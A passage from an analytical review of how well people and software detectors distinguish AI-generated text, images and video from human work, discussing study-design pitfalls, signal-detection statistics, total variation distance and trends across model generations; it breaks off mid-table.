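The warned-writers experiment's result depends heavily on one writer, who had seen the warning and never sent the chatbot a message. Judges picked this writer's two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without those two pieces, the overall figure drops from 54% to 52%, which by a rough calculation is not statistically significantly different from 50%, even if every answer counts as independent.

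Results for one AI system may not apply to another either. Groh and colleagues tested fake political videos and found that, on average, people spotted 72% of those with computer-generated speech and 83% of those with a voice actor. When they compared the two versions of each speech separately, the difference was statistically clear for only 5 of the 16, so a study of one speech could easily have missed it. According to *Is this real?*, a paper on how well people and machines detect deepfakes, human accuracy on deepfake videos has ranged from 58% to 89% across studies.

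Studies can address this by using dozens of items from each of several models and publishing the score for each item. Their statistical analysis should also treat the items, like the judges, as a sample.

### Warning the judges

Most discrimination tests begin with a warning that some of the items are AI-made. In a small study of women's text chats by Kober, Streit and Wood (2026), included in the review by Ramos, accuracy was 85% with a warning and 52% without.

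A 33-point gap is very large, but the sample was only 21 women. If all of them contributed to both figures and each counts as one observation, the plausible ranges for the two figures are 65–95% and 32–71%, so the true gap could be much smaller.

A warning doesn't always help this much. PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings* describes a test in which people watched several genuine videos and one deepfake. Without a warning, they seldom noticed anything unusual. Of those who were warned, 78% still failed to identify the deepfake. They were more likely to accuse a genuine video than the fake, partly because there were more genuine ones. Among people who picked only one video, 39% chose correctly, somewhat better than guessing.

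Telling judges that some items may be AI-generated changes what a test measures, from whether they notice AI content at all to whether they can find it when they are looking for it. A study therefore needs to report exactly what it told the judges and when. Groh and colleagues asked one group "What comes to mind" after each speech and checked whether anyone mentioned fakery, so that they could measure suspicion without creating it.

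### Expecting fakes

People who expect fakes will judge some real images to be fake. In an experiment reported in PsyPost's *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI generated*, researchers told participants that about half of the faces they had seen were AI-generated. All of the faces were real, but participants judged 44% of them to be fake. Pavão's volunteers labelled the same share of real pictures as AI. A high false alarm rate can therefore come from the instructions alone, whatever the quality of the AI images.

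The true share of AI items can also affect people's answers. In *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence* (Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, 2023), people watched short videos of faces and learned after each answer whether they were right. When half the videos were fake, people caught 73% of the fakes. When only a fifth were fake, a different group caught 55%. The two groups didn't differ significantly in their ability to tell fake videos from real ones, but the second group was more reluctant to answer "fake".

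If sensitivity was exactly the same, the false alarm rate would have fallen from 28% to about 14%. Overall accuracy would have risen from 73% to about 80%, even though people caught a smaller share of the deepfakes, because most of the videos were now real. A writer could truthfully report either that people had got worse at catching deepfakes or that they had got better at telling them from real videos.

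Groh and colleagues found almost no such effect with political speeches, whether 20% or 80% were fabricated. The difference may be because their participants didn't learn the share of fakes or whether their answers were right, so they had less chance to notice that fakes were rare or common. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that feedback changes how people respond to rare targets in other visual tasks.

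A study can use AI output for half of its items and tell the judges so, or it can vary the share of AI items at random to see whether that affects the results.

### Judges who aren't trying

If a quarter of the judges click at random and the rest are right 70% of the time, the study will report 65%.

The warned-writers experiment shows signs of this. The website made judges wait ten seconds before answering, and a quarter of the answers arrived within about 0.6 seconds after that. These fast answers favoured the warned writer 48% of the time, compared with 55–57% for the slower ones. Distraction has a similar effect. When Josephs and colleagues had people count digits while watching the videos, the hit rate fell from 73% to 67%.

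Unpaid volunteers can give different results from paid participants. Groh and colleagues ran the same test with 501 people they had recruited and with 41,313 who found the website by themselves. For videos with sound and no subtitles, accuracy was 86% among the recruits and 83% among the volunteers. For audio alone it was 81% and 74%, and for written transcripts 57% and 43%. Carelessness can't explain the 43%, because random answers would give 50%. Something in the transcripts must have misled the volunteers.

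Paying for correct answers may not help. Josephs and colleagues cite an earlier deepfake study in which financial incentives made no difference.

A more common remedy is an attention check, but this can introduce its own bias. Kamali and colleagues excluded anyone who failed to recognise one obviously AI-generated image. This removes careless visitors but also attentive ones who are very bad at spotting AI, which raises the average score. A check unrelated to the skill being tested, such as an instruction to click a particular button, would avoid the problem. Researchers should choose the exclusion rule before they see the data and report the results with and without the excluded people.

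### "No better than chance"

If a study is too small, its result may not be significantly above 50% even when people can tell AI items from human ones.

Suppose that eight raters in a study have an average accuracy of 56%. Treat this as a sample of eight, with each rater as one observation. A standard formula for the 95% interval, the range of true accuracies that fit the result reasonably well, is the Wilson interval:

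(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the accuracy (0.56), n is the sample size (8) and z is 1.96. That gives:

(0.56 + 0.24 ± 1.96 × √(0.031 + 0.015)) ÷ 1.48 = 0.54 ± 0.28

The interval runs from about 26% to 82%, so the result is consistent with people being either very bad at the task or good at it.

Ramos applies this method to the 30 studies in the review, 12 of which had 21 raters or fewer. With 21 raters, accuracy has to exceed 71% for the whole interval to be above 50%. With eight, it has to exceed 84%, and with two, even a perfect score isn't enough. In one study, two raters identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, yet by this measure they did no better than chance.

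Counting only the raters ignores how many judgments each one made. Someone who is right about 97 statements out of 100 isn't guessing. But treating every judgment as independent makes the interval too narrow. If the eight raters had each judged 50 texts, the interval around 56% would shrink to 51–61%, even though all 400 judgments came from only eight people, who may differ in skill.

A better method calculates the interval from each rater's own score. If the eight scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval would be about 48–64%. Even this interval applies only to the 50 texts in the test. To generalise to other texts, the researchers would need a model that allows for differences between texts as well as between raters.

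Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that people are close to guessing. They first choose the largest difference from 50% that would be too small to matter, such as five points either way. They then test whether accuracy is significantly above 45% and whether it is significantly below 55%. If both tests succeed, they can conclude that accuracy is near chance. Researchers usually do this by checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%.

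The eight-rater study would fail by a wide margin. Its result is inconclusive, so it isn't evidence that people are guessing. If true accuracy were exactly 50%, a study would need about 860 independent judgments for an 80% chance of passing, and more if the same people judged many items.

An equivalence test also separates statistical significance from practical importance. A huge study might find that 51% accuracy is significantly above chance and also within a five-point margin of it. But the researchers have to fix the margin in advance, since almost any result will pass if the margin is wide enough.

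A small sample can also distort results for individual images. Kamali and colleagues report that 17% of AI images had scores consistent with guessing when people had unlimited time, and 43% when they had one second. Elsewhere, they describe the same percentages as images with scores below chance. If the first description is right, part of the 43% could come from having too few one-second judgments of each image, because a wide margin of error makes more scores consistent with guessing.

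### What gets published and repeated

In many fields, journals prefer studies that find an effect, so null results tend to go unpublished. Discrimination tests could have the opposite bias, because "people can't tell" is the more exciting result. Suppose true accuracy is 55% and many teams each collect 100 independent judgments. About 18% of the teams will score 50% or lower by luck. If only those teams publish, people will appear to be guessing.

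It's hard to know how much this has happened. Reviewers can't count unpublished studies, and Ramos screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 search results. Preregistration helps because it commits researchers to a design and an analysis before they see the results. Groh and colleagues preregistered their five main experiments.

Studies with similar accuracies can also reach opposite conclusions. Ramos's review includes 17 studies that cast doubt on whether people can do better than chance, with accuracies from 28% to 67%, and six that concluded they can, with accuracies from 61% to 100%. The 67% came from a study with six raters, while a score of 66% from 576 Hungarian readers was counted as evidence that people can tell the difference.

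Headlines can also misreport a study's result. PC Gamer's *Microsoft study suggests folks can't spot the difference* (July 2025) covered Microsoft's image quiz, in which players were right 62% of the time. The article's original headline said that people "can't tell the difference" about 62% of the time, which turned the accuracy into an error rate. The site corrected this the next day, but the new headline still opens by suggesting that people can't spot the difference, even though players did better than chance.

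Summaries of a study can also overstate how well people did. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025), an article from the business school where one of Kamali's co-authors works, people could tell real from fake in about five out of six images. Their accuracy was 75%. The "five out of six" probably comes from the 17% of AI images with scores consistent with guessing, which leaves 83% that people identified better than chance. An image can be in that 83% even if a third of the people who see it get it wrong.

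## Do the results form a trend over time?

A few of the results do form a trend. When researchers repeat a test with the same design and a larger or newer model, people usually get worse at recognising the model's output. But each of these series covers only a few models, and accuracy in most of them is already close to 50%. Combining all the published studies doesn't produce a longer trend, because the studies differ from one another more than the models do.

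### Eight sizes of GPT-3

The oldest series comes from OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, in which Tom Brown and colleagues tested eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Each version wrote news articles of about 200 words for real headlines, and around 80 people in the US judged them alongside the human articles. A program chose the outputs, so nobody could pick the best ones.

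Readers were right 76% of the time with the smallest version, 60–68% with the next five, 55% with the 13-billion-parameter version and 52% with the largest. They were right 86% of the time with a deliberately bad model, included to check that they were paying attention.

On average, accuracy fell by seven or eight points for each tenfold increase in size. The largest version was more than ten times the size of the 13-billion-parameter one, but accuracy fell by only three points between them, which could be chance. The largest version was much more capable on other tasks, but readers were already so close to guessing that this test could hardly measure the difference.

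It's also hard to forecast from this curve. OpenAI tested all eight versions in the same year, so the curve shows the effect of size, not time. Developers have since learned to get much better writing from small models. The version with 6.7 billion parameters scored 60% in 2020, yet in the later news test by Loth and colleagues, Mistral 7B was about as hard to spot as GPT-4o.

### Epoch AI's image series

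The most recent series covers images. Das and Luke Emberson published it on 3 December 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The main result is a 17-point fall, from about 71% for early Midjourney models to 54% for models released since 2025.

As worded, both figures are hit rates, the share of AI-generated images that US adults identified. The headline result doesn't include a false alarm rate, so it doesn't establish that people are "close to chance". People who flag 54% of AI images are guessing if they also flag 54% of real photographs. If they flag only 24% of real photographs, the rate for real videos in the test by Shykula and colleagues, their d′ is about 0.8.

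The missing false alarm rate also affects how to interpret the 17-point fall. Suppose different people judged the old and new images, and the second group was less suspicious. If the false alarm rate fell from 40% to 24%, d′ would be about 0.8 both times, and the whole fall would come from a change in response bias. If the same people saw old and new images mixed together, a single false alarm rate would apply to both. The fall would then have to come from the images, and the shared judges would link the old and new results.

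The results also depend on which generators are tested. The 71% is for one company's early models, and other early generators may have been easier or harder to recognise. In Guo and colleagues' comparison of five face generators, the oldest generator's images were the hardest to spot, probably because it produced only faces. A series should therefore compare generators of the same kind.

### A survey repeated three times

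In three surveys, Conjointly, a market research company, has asked US adults to tell AI images from real photographs. Lee (2024), in *Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?*, covers the first two, and Lee (2025), in *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?*, adds the third. These surveys give results for both kinds of image, so it's possible to calculate d′.

| Survey | AI images identified | Real photos called AI | d′ | People who got at least 70% right |
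|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 56% | 43% | 0.33 | 25% |
| October 2024 | 48% | 49% | −0.03 | 10% |
| September 2025 | 52% | 51% | 0.03 | 9% |

People did slightly better than chance in 2023 and no better than chance by October 2024. The AI images came from FLUX.1 in the second survey and from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in the third. Lee reports that users considered the Google model a significant leap in realism, but the share of AI images that people identified rose by four percentage points.

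The drop in the last column looks larger, but that column reaches a floor too. In the third survey, people had to get 9 of 12 images right to reach 70%, and about 7% of people would do that by guessing. In the second, they had to get 10 of 14 right, which about 9% would do by guessing. The actual figures of 9% and 10% are therefore close to what guessing alone would produce.

The surveys used few images, and the images changed from one survey to the next. In September 2025, the share of people who correctly identified a real photograph ranged from 31% for a boat crew in Venice to 69% for an iguana. The AI version of the Venice scene also fooled most people. With only six pairs, the choice of images alone gives the overall accuracy a margin of error of about nine points. Overall accuracy fell by six points between 2023 and 2025, so the change in images could account for the whole fall.

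### The floor effect

A test becomes less informative well before accuracy reaches 50%. The table shows an invented series in which d′ halves with each new model and judges have no response bias. The last column shows how many judgments of each model researchers would need for an 80% chance of detecting the fall in d′, if the judgments were independent.

| d′ | Accuracy | Fall from the previous model | Judgments needed per model |
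|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | | |
| 1 | 69% | 15 points | 120 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 9 points | 410 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 5 points | 1,600 |
| 0.125 | 52% | 2.5 points | 6,300 |
| 0.0625 | 51% | 1.2 points | 25,000 |

Every model in this series improves on the last by the same proportion, but on a graph of accuracy, progress seems to slow down and stop. Someone who extended the early part of the line would expect accuracy to fall far below 50%.

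Each halving of d′ also takes about four times as many judgments to detect as the one before. A study with a few hundred people can detect the first few halvings, but it can't distinguish the last two models in the table.

Accuracy can fall below 50% when judges notice a difference between AI and human work but mistake which is which, as happened with some AI poems and faces. So a fall from 50% to 40%, or a win rate that rises above 50%, doesn't mean AI output has become more like human work.

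### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

In the best recent comparison for text, judges still did somewhat better than chance. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) used a psychological test with short stories about things like deception and irony. Each story ends with a question about what a character thinks or does. Judges read a story and two answers, one by a person and one by an OpenAI model, and knew there was one of each.

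The first round used GPT-4 (2023) and the second used GPT-5 (2025). The stories, the design and the recruitment website stayed the same. The GPT-4 round had 1,904 judges and the GPT-5 round had 1,920, who each made one judgment. All the answers were correct, so a mistake about the story couldn't give the author away. The models had no instructions to imitate a person.

Half the judges had to pick the AI's answer and the other half had to pick the human's.

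| Task | d′ with GPT-4 | d′ with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the AI's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| Pick the human's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |

In the first task, this is roughly a fall from three-quarters of judgments correct to two-thirds. In the second, it is a fall from a little over 70% to about 55%. (The way Zhao and colleagues calculate d′ gives values about 1.4 times as high as the usual formula for forced choice, so these figures aren't comparable with the ones for images, video or chatbots.)

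The two tasks are logically the same, since anyone who knows which answer is the AI's also knows which is the human's. Yet with GPT-5, the wording changed d′ by 0.50, nearly as much as the 0.59 difference between the two models in the first task. A series of tests that switched wordings could therefore show a large rise or fall even if the AI hadn't changed.

The human answers changed between rounds because Zhao and colleagues collected new ones for the GPT-5 comparison. Some of the new writers could have used a chatbot, which would have made the task harder. This can't have been very common, because a simple statistical model using 12 features, including length, punctuation and typing errors, still identified the AI's answer in about 93% of cases.

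The same kind of statistical model had been right 98% of the time with GPT-4. GPT-5's answers were somewhat more like human ones than GPT-4's, but many differences remained. People's accuracy fell further than the statistical model's.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that people were using an outdated clue, the length of the answer. GPT-4's answers were longer than the human ones, and judges in the first round correctly treated length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were not reliably longer, but judges in the second round still gave length a lot of weight. They made little use of clues that would have helped them identify GPT-5, such as its dense punctuation and lack of typing errors.

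### Judges change too

In the GPT-5 round, judges who often used chatbots were better than others at picking out the AI's answer. They paid attention to punctuation and typing errors, and didn't rely on length the way earlier judges had. Frequent users had no advantage in the GPT-4 round. They may differ from other people in other ways, but the results fit the idea that people learn how current models write.

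If so, part of the fall in scores between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may be temporary. People would do badly when a new model's output lacked an old pattern they had relied on, until they noticed its new ones. A study run just after a release would get a lower score than the same study a year later.

People have had more chances to learn what AI output looks like. Lee reports that the share of US adults who often used ChatGPT rose from 9% in June 2023 to 19% in October 2024. By September 2025, 45% had used it in the previous three months. But using chatbots doesn't necessarily help people spot AI images. In the September survey, people who had used AI tools identified 53% of the AI images, while those who had only heard of the tools identified 52%.

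Deliberate training can have a larger effect. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 intelligence analysts a 30-minute course on AI images. The analysts' accuracy rose by nine points, about half the fall in Epoch AI's series. Most of the gain came from real images, where accuracy rose by 14 points, so a series that tracked only accuracy on AI images would not have shown most of it.

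How well training works may depend on the method. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) write in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* that teaching people to look for specific flaws has mostly been ineffective. They base their own method on people's overall impression of a face.

A time series of discrimination tests therefore measures the difference between how fast AI output improves and how fast people learn to recognise it. The series can show how often people mistake AI images for real ones in a given year, but measuring how much the generators have improved requires linking the tests to separate the two effects.

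### Pooling the studies

Another way to look for a trend is to average the results of every study. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) is the largest analysis of this kind, with 56 papers and 86,155 participants. It covers AI-generated text, images, video and audio. The average accuracy was 55.5%.

| Medium | Results | Average accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
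| Audio | 8 | 62% | 38–83% |
| Video | 26 | 57% | 48–67% |
| Images | 18 | 53% | 42–65% |
| Text | 15 | 52% | 37–66% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 49–62% |

The same researchers' preprint, *As good as chance*, described performance as "consistently at chance level". The published version says more carefully that performance was not significantly above chance. The interval for audio is so wide that the result is inconclusive.

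The paper's second summary, based on odds ratios, puts the chance of detecting a deepfake at 39%, possibly because this figure is closer to a hit rate, while the 55.5% also counts correct answers on real items. Cooke and colleagues found a similar gap between hit rate and accuracy. A forecaster who compared this 39% with an accuracy figure from another paper would see a change that hadn't happened.

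Diel and colleagues analysed the results by medium and by whether people had help, such as training with feedback or support from AI. With help, average accuracy was 65%. They don't report an analysis by year, which would be hard to interpret anyway because the mix of studies changes. By these averages, accuracy would be ten points higher in a year with only audio studies than in a year with only text, even if neither technology had changed. The paper also includes only "high-quality" deepfakes. If researchers judged quality by the standards of the time, the weaker early fakes would be missing, which would hide some of the progress.

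Ramos's review of studies from 2025 and 2026 gives no average, and its 34 estimates range from 28% to 100%. Both extremes come from small and unusual tests. The lowest is from 20 language instructors who tried to recognise machine translations into Arabic, and the highest is from two expert poets who each identified one AI poem.

This review doesn't break down its results by year or by AI model either. Ramos suggests that human accuracy "has not meaningfully improved over time", but bases this on the new results resembling earlier ones. Two years of publications that test many different things can't show whether accuracy has gone up or down.

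### Differences between studies are larger than the trend

The size of the problem is clearest with images from 2025. People were right 54% of the time in Pavão's test and 85% of the time in the portrait test that Kim and colleagues reanalysed. The images were about the same age, yet the 31-point gap is nearly twice the fall that Das reports for about three years of progress.

With a gap this large, the choice of studies can produce almost any trend. In the website experiment covered by Kellogg Insight, people were right about 75% of the images, and the AI images came from 2024 or earlier. From there, the score falls 21 points in a year if the next study is Pavão's, rises 10 if it is the portrait study, and falls 13 if it is Microsoft's quiz, in which players scored 62% according to Roca and colleagues.

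Chatbots have the same problem, since a persona prompt alone raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%.

Averaging out such differences would take many more studies. Diel and colleagues' interval for images implies that individual results had a standard deviation of roughly 24 points. A reviewer would need about 30 image results from each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a 17-point fall between them, and the whole review contains 18. Far fewer are enough if the studies share a design, because most of the variation between them disappears.

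### Results arrive late

Academic results can also be well out of date by the time they are published. Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026, 14 months after the release of the GPT-5 version they tested. Ramos includes a March 2026 paper on whether surgeons can recognise manuscripts written by ChatGPT-4, a model from 2023. The surgeons were right 54% of the time. On a graph by publication date, this result would come after the 2025 tests of much newer systems.

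Reviews add a further delay. Diel and colleagues last searched for studies in October 2024, so their 55.5% figure can't cover any model released after that, though people may still cite it as current.

In Epoch AI's series, people's accuracy with images falls by roughly five or six points a year. At that pace, a result that appears 14 months after the release of the model it tested will be about six points too high for the newest generators. The delay matters less once accuracy is near 50%, because accuracy then has little further to fall.

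Commercial surveys are published faster. Conjointly ran its survey in early September 2025 and published the results on September 25. But it used only 12 images, while Zhao and colleagues used about 120 pairs of answers for each model and described their method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

### Which series can forecasters use?

The GPT-3 series is good evidence that larger models of the same kind produce text that is harder to recognise as AI-written. It could not measure further progress after 2020, when people's accuracy on the largest version's text was 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Conjointly's survey reached the same limit in October 2024. Repeating it could show whether people have become better at spotting AI images, but another result near 50% would give almost no information about the generators.

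The comparison by Zhao and colleagues has room for roughly one more drop in d′ as large as GPT-5's, which would take the result for picking the AI's answer from 0.77 to about 0.2. When judges pick the human's answer instead, d′ is already 0.27, so it has almost no room to fall. Future rounds should reuse the GPT-4 and GPT-5 answers so that any learning by the judges can be detected.

Epoch AI's series is the most useful one for images, as it includes models released since 2025 and can add new ones. So far it supports only the conclusion that US adults miss more images from recent generators than from early Midjourney models. The series' hit rate could keep falling even after people can no longer tell the difference, because a hit rate has no floor at 50%. Participants in Högemann and colleagues' study, for example, flagged FLUX.1-dev's images as AI less often than real photographs. With a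 false alarm rate for each group of images, forecasters could tell whether a further fall came from better images or from more trusting judges.

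## What can still be measured once most people are guessing?

AI output can differ a great deal from human work even when most people can't tell them apart. Ordinary readers mostly score near 50% on AI text, yet the best detectors catch 97% of it with almost no false alarms. Researchers can keep measuring the difference by giving judges more evidence or by finding better judges, including software, but either approach changes what the score means.

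### What a score of 50% leaves open

Statisticians measure how far two sources differ with total variation distance, or TV. It is 0 when both sources produce every possible text equally often, and 1 when no text could come from both. If P(x) is the chance that a source produces the text x:

TV = ½ × the sum, over all texts x, of |P(x) for AI − P(x) for humans|

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, uses TV to work out how well a perfect judge could do. This judge knows how often each source produces every text and always names the likelier one, so mistakes come only from texts that both could have written. When half the items are AI-made:

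best possible accuracy = ½ + ½TV

Suppose product reviews differ only in whether they end with a summary, a recommendation or a joke. AI reviews end with a summary 50% of the time, a recommendation 30% and a joke 20%. For human reviews, the figures are 30%, 30% and 40%. The differences are 20, 0 and 20 points, so TV is 0.2 and the best possible accuracy is 60%. A judge can reach that accuracy by answering "AI" for summaries, "human" for jokes and either for recommendations.

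Nobody can calculate the total variation distance (TV) between real AI and human writing, because there are too many possible texts. But any judge's results set a minimum for it, since the hit rate minus the false alarm rate can't be larger than TV. Readers with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 40% show that TV is at least 0.2. Readers who score exactly 50% set a minimum of 0, so TV could still have any value.

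A score below 50% is more informative than a score of 50%. Porter and Machery's poetry readers were right 46.6% of the time, so reversing their answers would have given 53.4%. The total variation distance (TV) between the AI and human poems was therefore at least about 0.07. The detector Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 0.01% of human texts, which implies a TV of about 0.97 or higher for the texts in its test.

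TV also depends on whose writing the researchers use. Schnell points out that neither human nor AI prose has a single distribution. He describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Another team built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions exam, and these were almost perfect and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native speakers.

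### Adding up weak evidence

A judge who is nearly guessing about one item can do much better with many items from the same source. Imagine a social media account that posts either only AI images or only real photographs. Each picture gives the judge a faint impression. Over n pictures, the gap between the AI total and the human total becomes n times as large, but the random variation grows only by √n, because high and low impressions partly cancel out. So:

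d′ for n items = √n × d′ for one item

An unbiased judge needs a d′ of about 2.56 to be right 90% of the time. If each picture has a d′ of 0.2, as in Pavão's test, the judge needs (2.56 ÷ 0.2)², or about 164 pictures, to reach that accuracy. With a d′ of 0.5, the judge needs about 27. On a single picture, the judge would be right 54% of the time with a d′ of 0.2 and 60% with a d′ of 0.5.

Pooling pictures into sets raises accuracy far enough above chance that a further decline can be measured. If the next generator halved sensitivity (d′) from 0.2 to 0.1, accuracy on single pictures would drop from 54% to 52%, which few studies could detect. On sets of 164, it would drop from 90% to 74%. Pooling saves less work than it seems to, because somebody still has to look at all the pictures.

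The calculation also assumes an ideal judge and independent items. Posts from one account tend to resemble each other, so the hundredth adds less information than the first. If impressions of pictures from the same account had a correlation of only 0.1, a judge with a d′ of 0.2 for a single picture would never exceed about 62% accuracy, however many pictures the account contained.

### Does detection have to fail?

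Two groups drew nearly opposite conclusions from this mathematics in 2023. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on a detector's AUROC. This is the chance that it gives a random AI text a more AI-like score than a random human text, which is the same as its accuracy in a forced choice. The limit is:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − ½TV²

If the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is 0.2, no detector can score above 68%. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as language models improved, until even the best detector did little better than guessing. Their evidence that more advanced models have a smaller TV came from simulations and estimates.

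Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that this conclusion was too pessimistic because a judge may have more than one text. If TV for a single text is above zero, TV for a set of texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the set grows. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the debate, notes that longer texts can have the same effect.

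As Schnell says, the two results don't contradict each other. How fast total variation distance (TV) will shrink and how much text a judge will have remain in dispute. Once two sources are very similar, halving TV means a judge needs roughly four times as many texts for the same accuracy. A platform may have hundreds of posts from one account, but a teacher may have only one essay.

So far, the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing is still large enough for the best detectors to work on ordinary AI text. Pangram's 97% result comes from single documents averaging about 750 words.

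### Longer looks and longer texts

In 2019, Sharon Zhou and colleagues introduced HYPE, a test of image generators that measures the shortest time people need to see a picture to tell whether it is AI-generated or a photograph. The test shows each picture for a fraction of a second and adjusts the time according to the judge's answers. People should need more time to identify images from a better generator.

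Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues found that viewing time affects accuracy, but this measure is most useful for images that people can eventually recognise as AI-generated. If people are still guessing with unlimited time, viewing time can't be used to compare generators.

Using longer texts leaves more room to raise readers' accuracy. If readers had a d′ of 0.2 for each 350 words, the length of the stories in Mark Lawrence's blog test, then under the √n rule an ideal reader would be about 78% accurate on a 20,000-word novella. The real figure could be lower, because a habit repeated in every chapter isn't a new clue each time. It could also be higher, because a long story has many more places for contradictions to appear.

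A series of tests could report how long a text must be for readers to tell AI from human writing with 75% accuracy. That length could keep growing as models improved, until the texts were too long for anyone to be willing to read. This measure would also be more relevant to publishers, who buy whole books.

Longer conversations have helped less than this reasoning suggests. Jones and Bergen found only a small, uncertain gain when they tripled the length of their games. *Inverse Turing Bench* reports that human accuracy in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games stayed near chance at most conversation lengths. That comparison is weak because the longest groups contained few conversations and the mix of AI systems differed between groups. But small talk may keep producing the same few clues.

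### Expert and trained judges

Some readers are much better than average. Russell and colleagues (2025) found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing could recognise AI-written articles with high accuracy. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* that such readers rely on vocabulary, structure, grammar and originality, although the same cue can lead to different verdicts.

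A panel of frequent AI users could become much less accurate as AI writing improved, but their skill at spotting it would also change with the models they use.

Training gives researchers more control over what judges know. In a study published in June 2026, Dawel and colleagues first asked 45 people to judge whether faces were real or AI-generated. The participants then completed six training blocks of 96 tasks, as Yildirim (2026) describes in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*. In each task, they learned whether the faces were real or AI-generated and rated them on qualities such as symmetry, attractiveness and memorability. They weren't told how to use these impressions to spot AI. Afterwards they took another test with faces that weren't in the training.

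Every trained participant improved, and their average accuracy nearly doubled. A control group that took the test twice without training ruled out practice as the explanation. The trained participants also became better at knowing when they were right.

The score that "nearly doubled" probably started well below 50%, or it counts only AI faces. A score that starts at 50% can't nearly double unless almost everyone ends up near 100%, and only the best participants did. If it started below 50%, people could already see a difference before the training, and part of what they learned was which faces, AI or real, had which look. In the University of Victoria news release *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, MacLaurin gives the gain as "nearly 30 per cent". If that means percentage points, it would fit a rise from a little over 30% to a little over 60%.

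A study of super-recognisers, people exceptionally good at remembering faces, gives a clearer example of judges misreading what they see. The University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* reports that untrained super-recognisers caught 41% of faces made by StyleGAN3, a 2021 generator, while ordinary participants caught 31%. Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces* adds that super-recognisers also called about 39% of real faces fake, and ordinary participants about 46%.

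These rates give a d′ of about 0.05 for the super-recognisers and −0.4 for the ordinary participants, so the ordinary participants picked up more of a difference but tended to mistake fake faces for real ones and real ones for fake. After five minutes of training on common flaws, a new group of super-recognisers caught 64% of the fakes. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* found that training helped both groups by a similar amount.

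Training can also change response bias. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* tested 184 people and found that a short session left the trained group 2.8 points ahead of a control group. The trained participants became better at catching AI faces but worse at recognising real ones. The intelligence analysts in the study by Kamali and colleagues improved mainly on real images, so the direction of the effect varies between courses.

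A useful series of tests could give every new group of judges the same amount of practice with labelled examples from the newest generator. The scores would show how easily people can learn to see the remaining difference, and would depend less on outdated habits. But Dawel told MacLaurin that her team still had to find out whether its training works on faces from other generators. StyleGAN is an old generator, and a method that relies on how average its faces look may not work on faces from a newer one.

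### Text detectors

Language models used to be poor judges of AI text, but they have improved. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), the paper that reported Pangram's 97%, tested 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. Each model saw one document at a time, without tools or reference texts. On the same sample of 860 documents, accuracy at telling whether a human or an AI wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o (2024) to 75% for GPT-5.2 (2025) and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 (2026).

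The 94% is an average over four kinds of document, including some in which AI had written up or polished a person's ideas. On those, Fable 5.2 was right 81% of the time. It recognised 96.5% of the fully AI-generated documents and made no mistakes on the fully human ones. In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged just one of 9,687 human documents. (One of the authors works for Pangram's developer, but the results put general-purpose models level with its product.)

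The documents were the same throughout, so the scores rose over the years because the detectors improved, not because AI text became easier to recognise. Accuracy correlated closely with the models' general ability, at 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

The newest models can also identify the source of a single text much more precisely than "AI or human". Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with no list to choose from. Fable 5.2 could often name human authors too, and correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference.

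These finer tests would be poor for tracking progress over time, because their results depend on what the detector has already read. Opus 5.5 was given 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it and named none of the writers. Fable 5.2 identified the exact AI model behind one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026, compared with 64% of texts from three older models. The newest model will therefore nearly always look hardest to identify, whether or not it writes more like a person.

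Yuan and colleagues come closest to separating progress in writing from progress in detection. They used 15 language models as both writers and detectors, with 1,000 human texts and 1,000 texts from each model. The table groups the models by age and shows the average accuracy for each combination of writer and detector.

| Texts written by | Detectors from 2023–early 2024 | Detectors from 2024–25 | Detectors from 2026 |
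|---|---|---|---|
| Models from 2023–early 2024 | 51.5% | 61.8% | 94.6% |
| Models from 2024–25 | 51.9% | 61.9% | 95.1% |
| Models from 2026 | 52.6% | 57.7% | 91.5% |

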